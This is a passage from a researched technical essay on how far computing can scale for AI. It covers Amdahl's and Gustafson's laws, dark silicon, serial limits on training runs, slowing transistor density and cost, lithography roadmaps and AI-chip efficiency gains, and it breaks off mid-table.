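The same rule makes small cores attractive. If a designer replaces one core with four, each a quarter of the size, each small core runs at half the speed of the original, because the square root of a quarter is a half. Together, the four do twice as much work in the same area. They also use about the same power, because power use rises roughly with the number of transistors. In general, splitting a core into *n* parts multiplies the total output by √*n*, but each part runs at only 1/√*n* of the original speed. A program that can use only one core therefore runs more slowly on the new chip.

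### Amdahl's law

Amdahl (1967) argued against "prophets" who had been saying for over a decade that single computers had reached their limit. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in working programs did housekeeping, such as organising data, and that this share had hardly changed in ten years. This housekeeping seemed to be sequential. A specialised machine might halve it to 20% of the original work, but extra processors could then make the whole job at most five times as fast. Cutting housekeeping to a third, which he thought highly improbable, would raise the limit to about seven.

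His paper contains no equations, but the formula now known as Amdahl's law follows easily. Let a job take one unit of time on one processor, and let *p* be the share of that time spent on work that can be divided. With *N* processors the divisible part takes *p*/*N*, while the serial part still takes 1 − *p*. The speedup is the old time over the new:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N).

If 95% of a job can be split among 64 processors, the job takes 0.05 + 0.95/64, or about 0.065, of its original time, a speedup of about 15. Even with unlimited processors, the serial 5% remains, so the speedup can't exceed 20. If 99% can be split, 64 processors give a speedup of about 39, and the limit is 100. These figures are upper bounds, because the formula assumes that the parallel part divides evenly and that the processors lose no time communicating.

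Amdahl also made an economic argument, which has held up less well. Data on computers of the time suggested that performance rose with the square of cost, so twice the hardware in a single machine would give four times the performance. He estimated that two processors sharing a memory needed 2.2 times the hardware of one and delivered only 1.8 times the performance. By Pollack's time, performance rose only with the square root of the amount of hardware in a processor. One big processor had become a more expensive way to buy computing power than several small ones, and it kept an advantage only on the serial part of a program.

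### Gustafson's larger problems

In 1988 a group at Sandia National Laboratories reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors. Their programs simulated stress in a beam, surface waves and an unstable fluid. The serial share of each program was between 0.4% and 0.8%, which would limit speedups to about 110 to 200 under Amdahl's formula. Newspapers soon suggested that the group had disproved a basic law of computing, according to *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988).

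Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, explained that his group had enlarged the problems along with the machine. People who get a computer with more processors usually simulate a finer grid or more physical detail and wait about as long as before, rather than finish the old simulation sooner. The parallel work grows with the machine, while serial work such as loading the program stays roughly the same.

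Let *s* be the serial share of the time on the parallel machine. A single processor would need the same time for the serial part but *N* times as long for the rest. The scaled speedup is therefore

scaled speedup = s + (1 − s) × N.

With a serial share of 5% and 64 processors, Gustafson's formula gives a speedup of 0.05 + 0.95 × 64, or about 61. Amdahl's formula gave 15 for what looks like the same case. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out that the results do not conflict, because the serial percentages refer to different totals. In Gustafson's example, one processor would need 60.85 units of time for the enlarged problem, of which only 0.05 units, or 0.08%, are serial. With a serial share of 0.08%, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of about 61.

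Amdahl's law applies when extra processors are used to finish a fixed task sooner, while Gustafson's law applies when they are used to do more work in the same time, as long as the serial part doesn't grow with the problem. This condition can fail even in physics simulations, because a finer grid often needs shorter time steps, and therefore more of them, and each step has to wait for the one before.

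Amdahl's law applies to Yudkowsky's series because its AI researchers must finish the same research in half the time each round. Moravec and Good needed only a machine that does more work in the same time.

### Cores of different sizes

After 2005, chip designers had to choose between a few large cores, which run serial work quickly, and many small ones, which complete more parallel work. Hill and Marty (2008), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, combined Amdahl's law with Pollack's rule to find the best compromise. In their model, a chip has room for a fixed number of units, each enough for one small core, and the designer can merge *r* units into a larger core that runs √*r* times as fast. The table gives the highest possible speedup they calculated, relative to one small core, for several ways of dividing the chip when the program is 99% parallel.

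| How the chip uses its units | 64 units | 256 units | 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small cores only | 39 | 72 | 91 |
| Identical cores of the best size | 39 | 80 | 161 |
| One large core and many small ones | 49 | 166 | 531 |
| Units that merge for serial work and separate for parallel work | just under 60 | just under 223 | just under 782 |

Amdahl's ceiling of 100 holds only if the serial part runs at its original speed. On the largest chip, the best design with identical cores has about 100 cores of ten units each, and each runs serial work about three times as fast as a small core. The best design with one large core devotes almost a quarter of the chip to that core in order to speed up the serial part, which is only 1% of the original work. Amdahl made the same point in 1967, when he wrote that effort on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly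 as much.

Sun and Chen (2010) were more optimistic about chips with many cores because, like Gustafson, they expected problems to grow with the machines. But the number of cores in ordinary computers rose slowly. *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (Hill and Marty, 2017) compared a MacBook Pro from 2006, which had two cores, with the 2017 model, which had four. Doubling every two years would have produced about 90. Server chips gained cores faster, going from two to 28 in about a decade. Hill and Marty admitted that they had underestimated the effects of the end of Dennard scaling, after which every additional active core needed additional power. They also estimated that single cores were about 20 times slower than they would have been if speed had kept doubling every 18 months since 2003. The gap is probably larger, since their estimate implies that speed still grew about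 28% a year, well above the 5% to 19% that Dally gave.

### Dark silicon

Without Dennard scaling, a chip eventually contains more transistors than it can run at once. Engineers use the term "dark silicon" for the part that must stay switched off. *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2011) estimated how large this part would become and how much faster multicore chips could still get.

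They built their projection from three models. The first model described future transistors, using either the industry's official roadmap or a more conservative forecast. Under the roadmap, transistors would become 31% faster and use 35% less power with each generation, compared with 6% and 23% under the conservative forecast. The second model described the best cores that designers could build for a given area or amount of power, based on measurements of 152 real processors. The third model predicted how fast a chip with a given set of cores would run twelve test programs, chosen because they were highly parallel. The share of each program that could run in parallel ranged from 75% to 99.99%.

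For each generation from 45 to 8 nanometres, the group searched the possible designs, adding cores until the chip ran out of space or power, or until doubling the cores improved performance by less than 10%. They limited every design to the area and 125-watt power budget of a four-core, 45-nanometre Intel chip.

| | Industry roadmap | Conservative forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the 8-nanometre generation | 2024 | 2018 |
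| Average speedup over the four-core chip | 7.9× | 3.7× |
| Growth per year | 16% | 14% |

Five doublings would have given a speedup of 32. The "nearly 24-fold gap" in the paper's summary is the difference between 32 and 7.9, and the ratio is about four. Under the roadmap, 21% of the chip would have to stay dark at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8. The yearly growth rates are similar because the improvements in the conservative forecast are smaller, but the same five generations take ten years instead of fourteen.

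Limited parallelism or limited power alone was enough to hold most of the programs back. When the group assumed that 99% of each program was parallel, most still reached a speedup of only about 15 at 8 nanometres. When the group instead raised the power budget to as much as 500 watts, eight of the twelve programs still sped up no more than tenfold. The main obstacle in those eight was the serial part, much as Amdahl would have expected.

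The results interested people who worried about advanced AI. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded, interviewed Esmaeilzadeh about what the results meant for the long-term trend in computing (Muehlhauser (2013), in *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon*). Esmaeilzadeh thought economics might end Moore's law before physics did. If customers gain little from extra transistors, they have less reason to buy new chips, and manufacturers can't recover the cost of developing the next generation. He said some colleagues found the paper too pessimistic, but that his group's early measurements suggested it was too optimistic.

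His economic argument depends on customers running programs like the twelve in the test. The 2011 paper already included an exception, ray tracing, which draws realistic images by following rays of light. The best chip for it at 8 nanometres had 4,864 cores and only 8% dark silicon. Hennessy (2020) dates the era of chips with ever more general-purpose cores to 2005–2017, and says it ended because of both Amdahl's law and the end of Dennard scaling. By 2017 many chips combined a few large cores with a graphics processing unit, or GPU, which has hundreds or thousands of simple cores. GPUs suit work that is more like ray tracing than ordinary software, and neural networks provide a great deal of it.

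### How a neural network divides its work

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. In each layer, the computer multiplies the incoming numbers by a large table of weights, the adjustable values that store what the network has learned. A language model's input is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each training step, the computer runs a batch of tokens forward through all the layers, measures the error, works backward to find how each weight contributed to it, and adjusts the weights.

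Almost all the arithmetic in a step is the multiplication of matrices, or tables of numbers. Multiplying a matrix of *I* rows and *K* columns by one of *K* rows and *J* columns produces *I* × *J* results, each a sum of *K* products. No result depends on any other, so different processors can compute them at the same time. Processors can also split a single sum between them and add up the parts afterwards. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates that a typical multiplication on one GPU during the training of Falcon-180B, a language model from 2023, involved matrices with dimensions of 12,288, 6,144 and 2,048. Such a multiplication requires about 155 billion products, which an Nvidia A100 GPU computes in roughly a millisecond.

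Engineers can therefore spread a training run over tens of thousands of GPUs. They give different tokens to different GPUs, split the weight matrices across GPUs, and place different layers on different machines. Some networks contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and send each token to only one or a few of them, so engineers can put the experts on separate GPUs too.

A neural network's layers are hard to run in parallel because each one needs the output of the layer before. If eight groups of GPUs hold successive layers and a whole batch passes through at once, seven groups are idle at any moment. Engineers reduce this idle time by cutting the batch into small pieces that follow one another through the layers, so the groups can work on different pieces at once. With 56 pieces, the idle share falls from 88% to 11%, and newer schedules fill nearly all the remaining gaps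 by postponing part of the backward calculation.

Moving data is a harder problem. The work in a matrix multiplication is proportional to the volume of a box with sides *I*, *J* and *K*, while the data a processor must read and write is proportional to the area of the box's faces. Halving all three sides cuts the work to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, so each operation needs twice as much data. As engineers divide the same training run among more GPUs, each GPU therefore spends a larger share of its time waiting for data.

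### What stays serial in training

Training steps have to happen in order, since each one starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Larger batches reduce the number of steps needed, because more tokens give a more accurate estimate of how to change the weights, which allows a bigger change in each step. Doubling a small batch nearly halves the number of steps, but doubling a very large one hardly reduces it, because an estimate that is already precise gains little from more data.

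Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula from earlier research to describe this:

progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + B/b),

where *b* is the batch size and *B* is a constant for a given stage of training, known as the critical batch size. A batch of size *B* achieves half of the maximum. Doubling it achieves two thirds, so twice the computation buys only a third more progress per step.

Larger models can use larger batches, which helps, but probably not enough. In their main scenario, the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute, the total number of operations in the run. A thousand times as much compute then gives a model with about 32 times as many weights, trained on 32 times as many tokens, in batches only about three times as large. Training takes ten times as many steps, and each step passes through about two and a half times as many layers. The problem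 grows with the machine, as Gustafson expected, but the chain of serial operations also gets longer, so his reply to Amdahl applies only partly to training.

Each step in that chain takes some minimum time, however many GPUs share the work. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for one matrix multiplication on an A100, and they assume a total of nine microseconds because messages between GPUs also take microseconds. Today's multiplications take at least a hundred times longer than that, so this minimum hardly matters yet.

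### The largest possible training run

From these delays Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate a hard limit. Consider a model with 100 blocks of layers, each of which needs two matrix multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back. At nine microseconds apiece, a training step takes at least 400 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds. Three months have room for about 2.2 billion such steps. With four million tokens per batch, the model can see at most 8.6 × 10^15 tokens. A widely used rule says that the most efficient training run uses about 20 tokens per weight, which implies 4.3 × 10^14 weights. Each weight requires about six operations per token, so the largest possible run is

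6 × (4.3 × 10^14) × (8.6 × 10^15) ≈ 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

Beyond that point extra GPUs don't help at all, which is the flat end of Amdahl's curve.

Data movement becomes a problem in much smaller training runs. The two researchers simulated runs of different sizes and searched for the fastest way to divide each among the GPUs. With Nvidia's H100, they found that efficiency starts to drop noticeably at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, which they defined as the point where GPUs fall below 80% of the speed that one can sustain alone. The figure for the older A100 is slightly higher, 3 × 10^28, because the H100's arithmetic improved more than its network connections did. This limit is softer than the one from delays, because adding GPUs still speeds up the run. But each one contributes less, so the run costs more than its size alone would suggest.

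The largest training run at the time used about 10^26 FLOP, and training compute was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that pace, developers would reach the soft limit around the end of 2027 and the hard limit about four years later.

Better hardware could postpone these dates. In the simulation, cutting all delays to a tenth raises the soft limit to 10^29 FLOP, and connecting all GPUs as quickly as those inside one machine raises it to 4 × 10^29. Doing both raises it to 5 × 10^31, although the researchers think this may be unrealistically optimistic. Larger batches could matter even more. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the useful batch size grows with roughly the cube root of training compute instead of the sixth root. If that holds for much larger models, the soft limit rises to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of more than 100,000, mostly because of uncertainty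 about training rather than chips. Money may also run out first, since a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at the rental prices of September 2024.

These limits assume three-month training runs. The largest possible run grows with the square of the time available, because a longer run allows both more steps and a larger model. Cutting the time to nine days therefore lowers both limits by a factor of 100. The hard limit falls to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP and the soft limit to 2 × 10^26, about the size of the largest runs of 2024. An intelligence explosion in which each generation of AI trains its successor from scratch, in less and less time, would reach the limits set by the serial steps of training much sooner than today's developers will. AI systems could avoid this by finding methods with fewer serial steps, or by improving existing models instead of training new ones.

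## The slowdown in transistor density and cost since 2011

Once single processors stopped getting much faster, gains in computing power came from adding transistors, either in extra cores or in the thousands of simple units on a GPU. Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts can still hold as long as manufacturers keep adding transistors and making them cheaper. Both trends have weakened, though by very different amounts. The number of transistors on a chip still doubles roughly every two to two and a half years. Density has grown only about 1.5-fold since 2020 at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's most advanced chips. The cost per transistor, which matters most to these forecasts, stopped falling quickly after about 2011 and has probably begun to rise.

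### Transistors per chip

The longest series show almost no slowdown. According to Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts*, the average microprocessor had 2,308 transistors in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, which is a doubling every 2.03 years. The Shape of Code fitted a line to Wikipedia's list of processors since 1970 and also found a doubling every two years.

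*Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026), The Stochastic Parrot's automated analysis of Wikipedia's list, splits the chips at the median year and finds that the doubling time lengthened from 2.08 to 2.44 years. This reduces growth over a decade from 28-fold to 17-fold. But the recent chips vary so much in size that the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16).

Jonathan Koomey, after whom Koomey's law is named, has reached a firmer conclusion with more data. Koomey (2026) writes in *MIT processor database just released* that he and Zachary Schmidt began compiling the characteristics of old processors about five years earlier, with funding from Sony PlayStation, and later merged their work with Neil Thompson's at MIT. The resulting database, which MIT released on 17 November 2026, builds on the one by Danowitz and colleagues and adds GPUs.

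A month earlier, *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026) had charted transistors per processor from 1975 to 2025 and concluded that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". The chart compares each year's geometric mean, which a few giant chips can't dominate, with a doubling every two years. That makes it a better guide to the typical processor than a comparison between two dates, though the largest chips may well have stayed closer to the old trend.

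Even where transistor counts keep doubling, they overstate progress in manufacturing, because designers can also add transistors by making chips bigger. A single die, the piece of silicon cut from a wafer, can't get much bigger. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto one field of the wafer at a time, and that field measures at most 26 by 33 millimetres. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chips approached this limit, and that the company responded in 2024 by joining several dies with very fast connections and selling them as one GPU.

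Nvidia's H100 (2022) has 80 billion transistors, and its B200 (2024) has 208 billion on two dies. The count rose 2.6-fold in two years, but each B200 die holds only about 1.3 times as many transistors as the H100. The rest of the increase came from using twice as much silicon, which adds to the cost of the chip.

### Density in logic and in memory

Density is a better measure of what manufacturers have achieved, but it varies across a chip. Logic circuits do the calculating. SRAM, or static random-access memory, stores data next to them, usually with six transistors per bit. Analog circuits handle tasks such as sending signals in and out of the chip. TSMC's headline density figure is for a "mixed" chip of 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog.

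The table covers TSMC's last two big steps, from N5 (its 5 nm node) to N3E (the main version of its 3 nm node) and from N3E to N2 (2 nm). The mixed figures come from AnandTech's *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node* and a later compilation by Tom's Hardware. The logic figure for N2 comes from SemiWiki.

| Gain in density | N5 to N3E | N3E to N2 | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic only | about 1.6× | up to 1.2× | about 1.9× |
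| SRAM only | none | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| Mixed chip | about 1.3× | 1.15× | about 1.5× |

TSMC began volume production of N5 in early 2020 and of N2 in late 2025. Doubling every two years would have raised transistor density about sevenfold in that time. At the actual rate, density takes about ten years to double for a mixed chip and about six years for logic alone.

The slowdown is worst for SRAM, whose memory cell occupied 0.021 square microns at both N5 and N3E. Designers had already packed these cells very tightly, and the transistors in a cell have to match closely for it to hold its bit, which gets harder as they shrink. At N2 the cell shrank to about 0.0175 square microns, according to 3DTested's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*. That allows about 38 million bits per square millimetre, and Intel claims the same density for its 18A node. Even so, cell density rose only 20% in almost six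 years.

The N2 figures fit together if the analog circuits did not shrink at all. The new chip then takes up

0.5/1.2 + 0.3/1.2 + 0.2 ≈ 0.87

of its old area, which is a density gain of 1.15. This calculation has the same form as Amdahl's law, with the parts that don't shrink in place of the serial work. If half of a chip can't shrink, even infinitely small logic would only double its density.

Shrinking transistors also improves their speed and power use less than it once did. Under Dennard's rule, one generation made a transistor 1.4 times as fast and halved its power at the same time. TSMC's N2 node offers either 10% to 15% more speed at the same power or 25% to 30% less power at the same speed. TSMC's next node, A16, is only 7% to 10% denser than an improved version of N2. Hennessy (2026), in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, notes that the time between nodes is increasing,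 and that the industry gave up its official roadmap about ten years ago because it had become too hard to follow.

### Cost per transistor

The cost of a transistor follows from the cost of the wafer:

cost per transistor = cost of a finished wafer / (transistors per wafer × share that work).

If a new node doubles transistor density and raises the cost of a wafer by 20%, each transistor costs 40% less. If the node raises density by only 15%, the same increase in wafer cost makes each transistor about 4% more expensive.

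For decades, each node doubled transistor density and the cost per transistor fell by 20% to 30% a year, according to James in *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*. At that rate, transistors became 9 to 35 times cheaper every decade. With a new node every two years, that decline fits wafer costs that rose by at most about 28% per node.

The slowdown is usually dated to the 28-nanometre node, which TSMC put into production in 2011. The lithography machines of the time used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and at finer nodes they could no longer print the closest lines in one exposure. Manufacturers had to split the pattern across two or more masks and print them in turn, which added steps to every wafer. Earlier shrinks had been cheap because they put more transistors on each wafer without adding steps.

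According to industry analyst Ben Bajarin's *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (2026), the cost per transistor was roughly flat for years before rising at the newest nodes. Bajarin estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make at N5 and will cost about $11 at A16, with a plausible range from the high single digits to the low teens. These estimates come from his own model, and he is more confident that the cost is rising than he is in the exact figures.

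Factory costs provide a rough check on this. Bajarin puts the investment needed to make 50,000 wafers a month at $16 billion for N5 and $28 to $30 billion for N2 and A16, about 1.8 times as much. This is partly because manufacturers could reuse 60% to 70% of their equipment at the last major transition but can reuse much less now. Density rises about 1.6-fold from N5 to A16, so investment per transistor would rise by only about 10% to 17%.

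The starting figure is uncertain. SemiAnalysis reports that TSMC planned to spend around $17 billion on its N5 site for more than 80,000 wafers a month, or less than $11 billion per 50,000. With that starting figure, investment per transistor rises by about 70%. Neither starting figure gives a doubling, so the rest would have to come from defects on very large chips, SRAM-heavy designs, other manufacturing costs, or TSMC's profit margin.

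Wafer prices support a similar conclusion. TSMC doesn't publish them, but unofficial estimates are about $17,000 for a 5 nm (N5) wafer and about $30,000 for a 2 nm (N2) one. Given the 1.5-fold gain in density, these estimates make a transistor nearly 20% more expensive at N2 than at N5, ignoring any difference in defects. The cost per transistor has therefore very probably stopped falling at the newest nodes, but the evidence that it is doubling is much weaker.

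Esmaeilzadeh had expected economics to end Moore's law before physics did. Bajarin thinks something like this would have happened without demand from AI developers, who earn enough from each chip to accept a higher price per transistor. Their demand keeps chipmakers introducing new nodes, but it does not restore the falling price per transistor that Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated.

### The price of finer lithography

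Extreme ultraviolet lithography, or EUV, was supposed to reverse the rise in costs. It uses light with a wavelength of only 13.5 nanometres, so a single exposure can replace several. The finest detail that a machine can print is roughly

0.32 × wavelength / numerical aperture,

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. Current EUV machines have an aperture of 0.33 and can resolve about 13 nanometres. High-NA machines, from the Dutch company ASML, have an aperture of 0.55 and can resolve 8.

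Intel was the first to adopt them. According to *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026), ASML shipped the first one to Intel for research in December 2023, and the first commercial one passed its acceptance tests at Intel's Oregon site in December 2025. The commercial rollout had been planned for 2024, according to eeNews Europe's *imec charts path beyond 1nm*.

TSMC has been much more reluctant to adopt High-NA machines. In 2024 Kevin Zhang, a senior executive, said he liked the machines' capabilities but not their price, which is more than $350 million each. TSMC planned both A16 and the following node, A14, without them. Existing machines can print the same patterns in two exposures, so High-NA saves money only if one of its exposures costs less than two on an existing machine.

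The new optics are also awkward for AI chips. They shrink the mask pattern eightfold in one direction instead of fourfold, so a mask of the usual size prints only half the usual field. A die as large as Nvidia's would not fit into one exposure, so the manufacturer would have to stitch two exposures together or the designer would have to divide the chip into smaller dies.

### New transistors and stacked chips

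Manufacturers can no longer rely on shrinking transistors, so they have started to rearrange the parts of a chip. Many of these changes involve the channel, the strip of silicon that carries current from source to drain. In the original flat transistor, the gate covers only the top of the channel. If the transistor is very short, the drain's electric field weakens the gate's control, and more current leaks through. In the 2010s manufacturers turned the channel into an upright fin with the gate on three sides. TSMC's N2 uses gate-all-around transistors, in which the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets and the gate surrounds each one. This reduces leakage at a given size, but it does not change the thermal spread of the electrons' energies, which stopped Dennard scaling.

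The next change is to deliver power from the back of the chip. Today the supply current enters at the top and may pass through 15 or more layers of wiring before it reaches the transistors, which wastes power and takes up space that signal wires could use. Manufacturers can instead thin the wafer from behind and put the supply wires on that side, which lets them pack the transistors more closely without shrinking them. Intel calls its version PowerVia, and TSMC is introducing its own, Super Power Rail, with its A16 process.

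After that, manufacturers hope to stack the transistors themselves. Logic circuits use two complementary types of transistor, n-type and p-type, which normally sit side by side with a gap between them. In a complementary field-effect transistor (CFET), one sits on top of the other. *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs*, from the Belgian chip research centre imec, explains that this removes the gap from the height of a logic cell. Intel's experiments suggest that logic could shrink by 30% to 50%. In June 2026 IBM unveiled a prototype with a "nanostack" design that doubles transistor density, but a prototype doesn't show what such chips would cost to mass-produce.

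Finally, designers can join separate dies. Small dies are less likely to contain a defect than one large die, so more of the silicon is usable, and each part of the system can use the node that suits it best. SRAM, for example, gains little from the newest node, so it can go on an older, cheaper one. This reduces system cost somewhat, but it doesn't make transistors on the newest node cheaper. Stacking has a similar weakness, since a second layer of transistors requires its own processing steps.

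### imec's roadmap to 2041

imec updated its roadmap for these technologies in May 2026. It runs from N2 in 2026 to a node called A2 in about 2041. Shilov (2026), in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, dates A3, the node before A2, to 2038.

The two dimensions of a standard logic cell, the building block from which designers assemble circuits, allow a comparison with Moore's law. Its width depends mainly on the distance from one transistor gate to the next, which imec expects to fall from 48 nanometres at N2 to 39 at A3. Its height should fall from about 132 nanometres to about 50. The area of a cell therefore shrinks by a factor of

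(48 × 132) / (39 × 50) ≈ 3.2

in twelve years, a doubling of density about every seven years. Moore's law would give a factor of 64. The figure leaves out the stacking of whole tiers of circuits, which imec expects after 2030 and which would put more transistors above each square millimetre.

Most of the gain in density comes from making cells shorter. TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026) reports that the spacing between gates will approach its practical limit after the A10 node, around 2030. This spacing has hardly changed for some time. imec gives 48 nanometres for N2, and The Chip Letter gives the same figure for 5 nm. imec expects gate-all-around transistors to be used until A10 and CFETs to replace them from about A7, in the early 2030s.

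The industry foresaw part of this slowdown. Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) describes an official forecast that by 2021 shrinking transistors would no longer be economical, and manufacturers would have to stack them instead. The forecast put stacking too early and was too pessimistic about wires, which have since become finer, but it was nearly right about the spacing between gates.

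The last steps on the roadmap are the most speculative, because they replace the silicon channel with materials only a few atoms thick. *Chips in the Flatland* (2026) compares processors made from such materials with early silicon ones. The new processors now have about as many transistors as the Intel 4004 of 1971 but run at around a hundredth of its speed. Their transistor counts have grown at about the pace of Moore's law since 2017, when the first one had 115. At that pace, they would need several more decades to catch up with today's silicon.

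### Is Moore's law dead?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said for years that Moore's law is dead. In September 2022, when customers complained about the price of new graphics cards, he replied that chip performance at a given cost no longer doubled every year and a half. Within days, Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, said the law still held.

Chipmakers had been defending Moore's law for some time. Holt (2016) argued for Intel in *Moore's Law* that the law had a path forward, and Luc van den Hove, then imec's chief executive, told a conference that "Moore's Law will not stop", according to eeNews Europe. PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap* drew the same conclusion from imec's plans, though those plans don't include features that actually measure 10 nanometres until 2039.

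Both sides have a commercial interest in their answer. Huang was defending high prices, while Intel and imec depend on customers and governments that expect the next node to be worthwhile. They were also talking about different quantities. Huang meant cost and performance, and the chipmakers mostly meant the number of transistors in a product, including products made from several dies.

Defenders of Moore's law concede some slowing when they go into detail. In late 2023 Gelsinger said the doubling time was closer to three years. Julien Ryckaert, a vice-president at imec, said in van Gerven's *CMOS goes 3D* (2024) that the power and performance gains from each new node had been slowing for over a decade while costs rose. imec's *Is Moore's law dead?* accepts that the law may be slowing "in its traditional interpretation", but expects other innovations to sustain or even surpass the progress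 the law predicted.

Intel's own definition of Moore's law includes a "minimal rise in cost", and Moore's original argument was about the cheapest way to make a component. By that standard, Huang is closer to the truth. The law no longer holds for price, and growth in density has slowed severely. It has held up best for transistor counts, which buyers can increase by paying for more silicon. Price was the important part for Moravec and Kurzweil, and further growth in computing per dollar now has to come mainly from using each transistor better, which AI chips have done a lot to achieve.

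### The distant limits of physics

Some writers on advanced AI answer worries about Moore's law by pointing out how far computers are from the limits of physics. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

k × T × ln 2

of heat, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Erasure turns two possible states into one, and the surroundings have to absorb the lost disorder as heat. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Physics World gives the energy of a switching event in a modern chip as femtojoules, or 10^−15 joules, which is several hundred thousand times as much. At the doubling time of 2.6 years that Koomey and Naffziger found, efficiency would take almost half a century to improve that much. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information,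 could in principle go below Landauer's limit.

The limit on speed is even further away. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated how fast a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" could run. Quantum mechanics limits how often a system with a given energy can change state, so Lloyd assumed the whole kilogram was converted into energy and got about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, puts current technology roughly 35 orders of magnitude below the theoretical limit. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, which would be as hot as a nuclear explosion.

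Other limits are much closer. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a typical estimate that conventional chips can't use less than about 100 femtojoules per operation, and puts modern AI chips in the picojoule range (1 picojoule is 1,000 femtojoules). This would leave room for perhaps a tenfold improvement.

But this limit depends heavily on what counts as an operation. Nvidia's B300 draws 1,100 watts and can perform up to 1.4 × 10^16 operations per second on 4-bit numbers, according to figures collected by Del Sozzo and colleagues. That is about 79 femtojoules per operation, already below the supposed limit, although a 4-bit operation does much less than a 16-bit one. Even at 100 femtojoules per operation, Moravec's 10^14 operations per second would take only 10 watts and Kurzweil's 10^16 would take a kilowatt, not counting the energy needed to move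 data.

Physics doesn't rule out computers far better than today's, but it gives no reason to expect them by a particular date. From 2020 to 2025, chips' energy use was hundreds of thousands of times above Landauer's limit, yet TSMC's transistor density rose by only about 50%. Progress over the next few years depends on whether manufacturers can print finer patterns, stack transistors with few defects, and find customers who will pay for the factories.

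## Specialised AI chips and the memory bottleneck since 2012

AI chips have improved much faster than the transistors in them. From 2012 to 2023, the peak speed at which one Nvidia GPU could run neural networks rose about 1,000-fold, and Nvidia's chief scientist credits smaller transistors with only a factor of 2.5. Most of the gain came from designing the chips around matrix multiplication and using shorter numbers, changes that designers can't repeat many times. These changes also sped up arithmetic more than memory, so AI chips often wait for data.

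### Where the thousandfold gain came from

*Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) divides the gain from Nvidia's 2012 K20X to its H100 into four factors. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the comparison to the B200.

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16× | 32× |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Newer manufacturing nodes | 2.5× | 3× |
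| Skipping zeros | 2× | 2× |
| More silicon per GPU | none | 2× |
| All factors multiplied | 1,000× | 4,800× |

The largest factor came from using shorter numbers, which works because neural networks tolerate rounding. The K20X worked with 32-bit numbers, and later GPUs added formats with 16, 8 and finally 4 bits. Long multiplication combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so the work grows roughly with the square of the length. In the estimates Dally uses, multiplying two 32-bit integers takes 3.1 picojoules, while multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2 picojoules, about a sixteenth as much.

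The second factor comes from spreading overhead over more arithmetic. Before a processor can multiply, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and then fetch the numbers. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules per instruction on a GPU. A 16-bit multiply-and-add takes only 1.5 picojoules, so 95% of the energy is overhead. Newer GPUs have instructions that multiply two small matrices at once. The 16-bit version uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic, which reduces the overhead to about a fifth of the total, and the 8-bit version reduces it to 16%. Ordinary processors have far more overhead. Dally's example is a phone processor that uses 250 picojoules to carry out a 16-bit addition instruction, although the addition itself takes only 0.032 picojoules.

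The factor of two for skipping zeros applies only if developers have set at least two of every four neighbouring weights to zero. Many networks don't meet this condition, but chip makers often include the factor in their advertised speeds.

A thousandfold gain is the most favourable measure of progress, because it compares 32-bit operations with 8-bit ones that do less. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that speed on 16-bit numbers grew 36% a year, or about 22-fold in a decade. The small factor Dally attributes to manufacturing also depends on how he divides the credit, because a unit that multiplies whole matrices needs room for many multipliers, and smaller transistors provide much of that room.

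The performance of the latest chips still depends heavily on the supply of transistors. The table compares the H100 with Rubin, the GPU that Nvidia brought into full production in 2026. The Rubin figures come from Nvidia, except for the transistor count, which is from the trade site Hashrate Index. All speeds exclude any gain from skipping zeros, and a petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP per second.

| | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | Increase |
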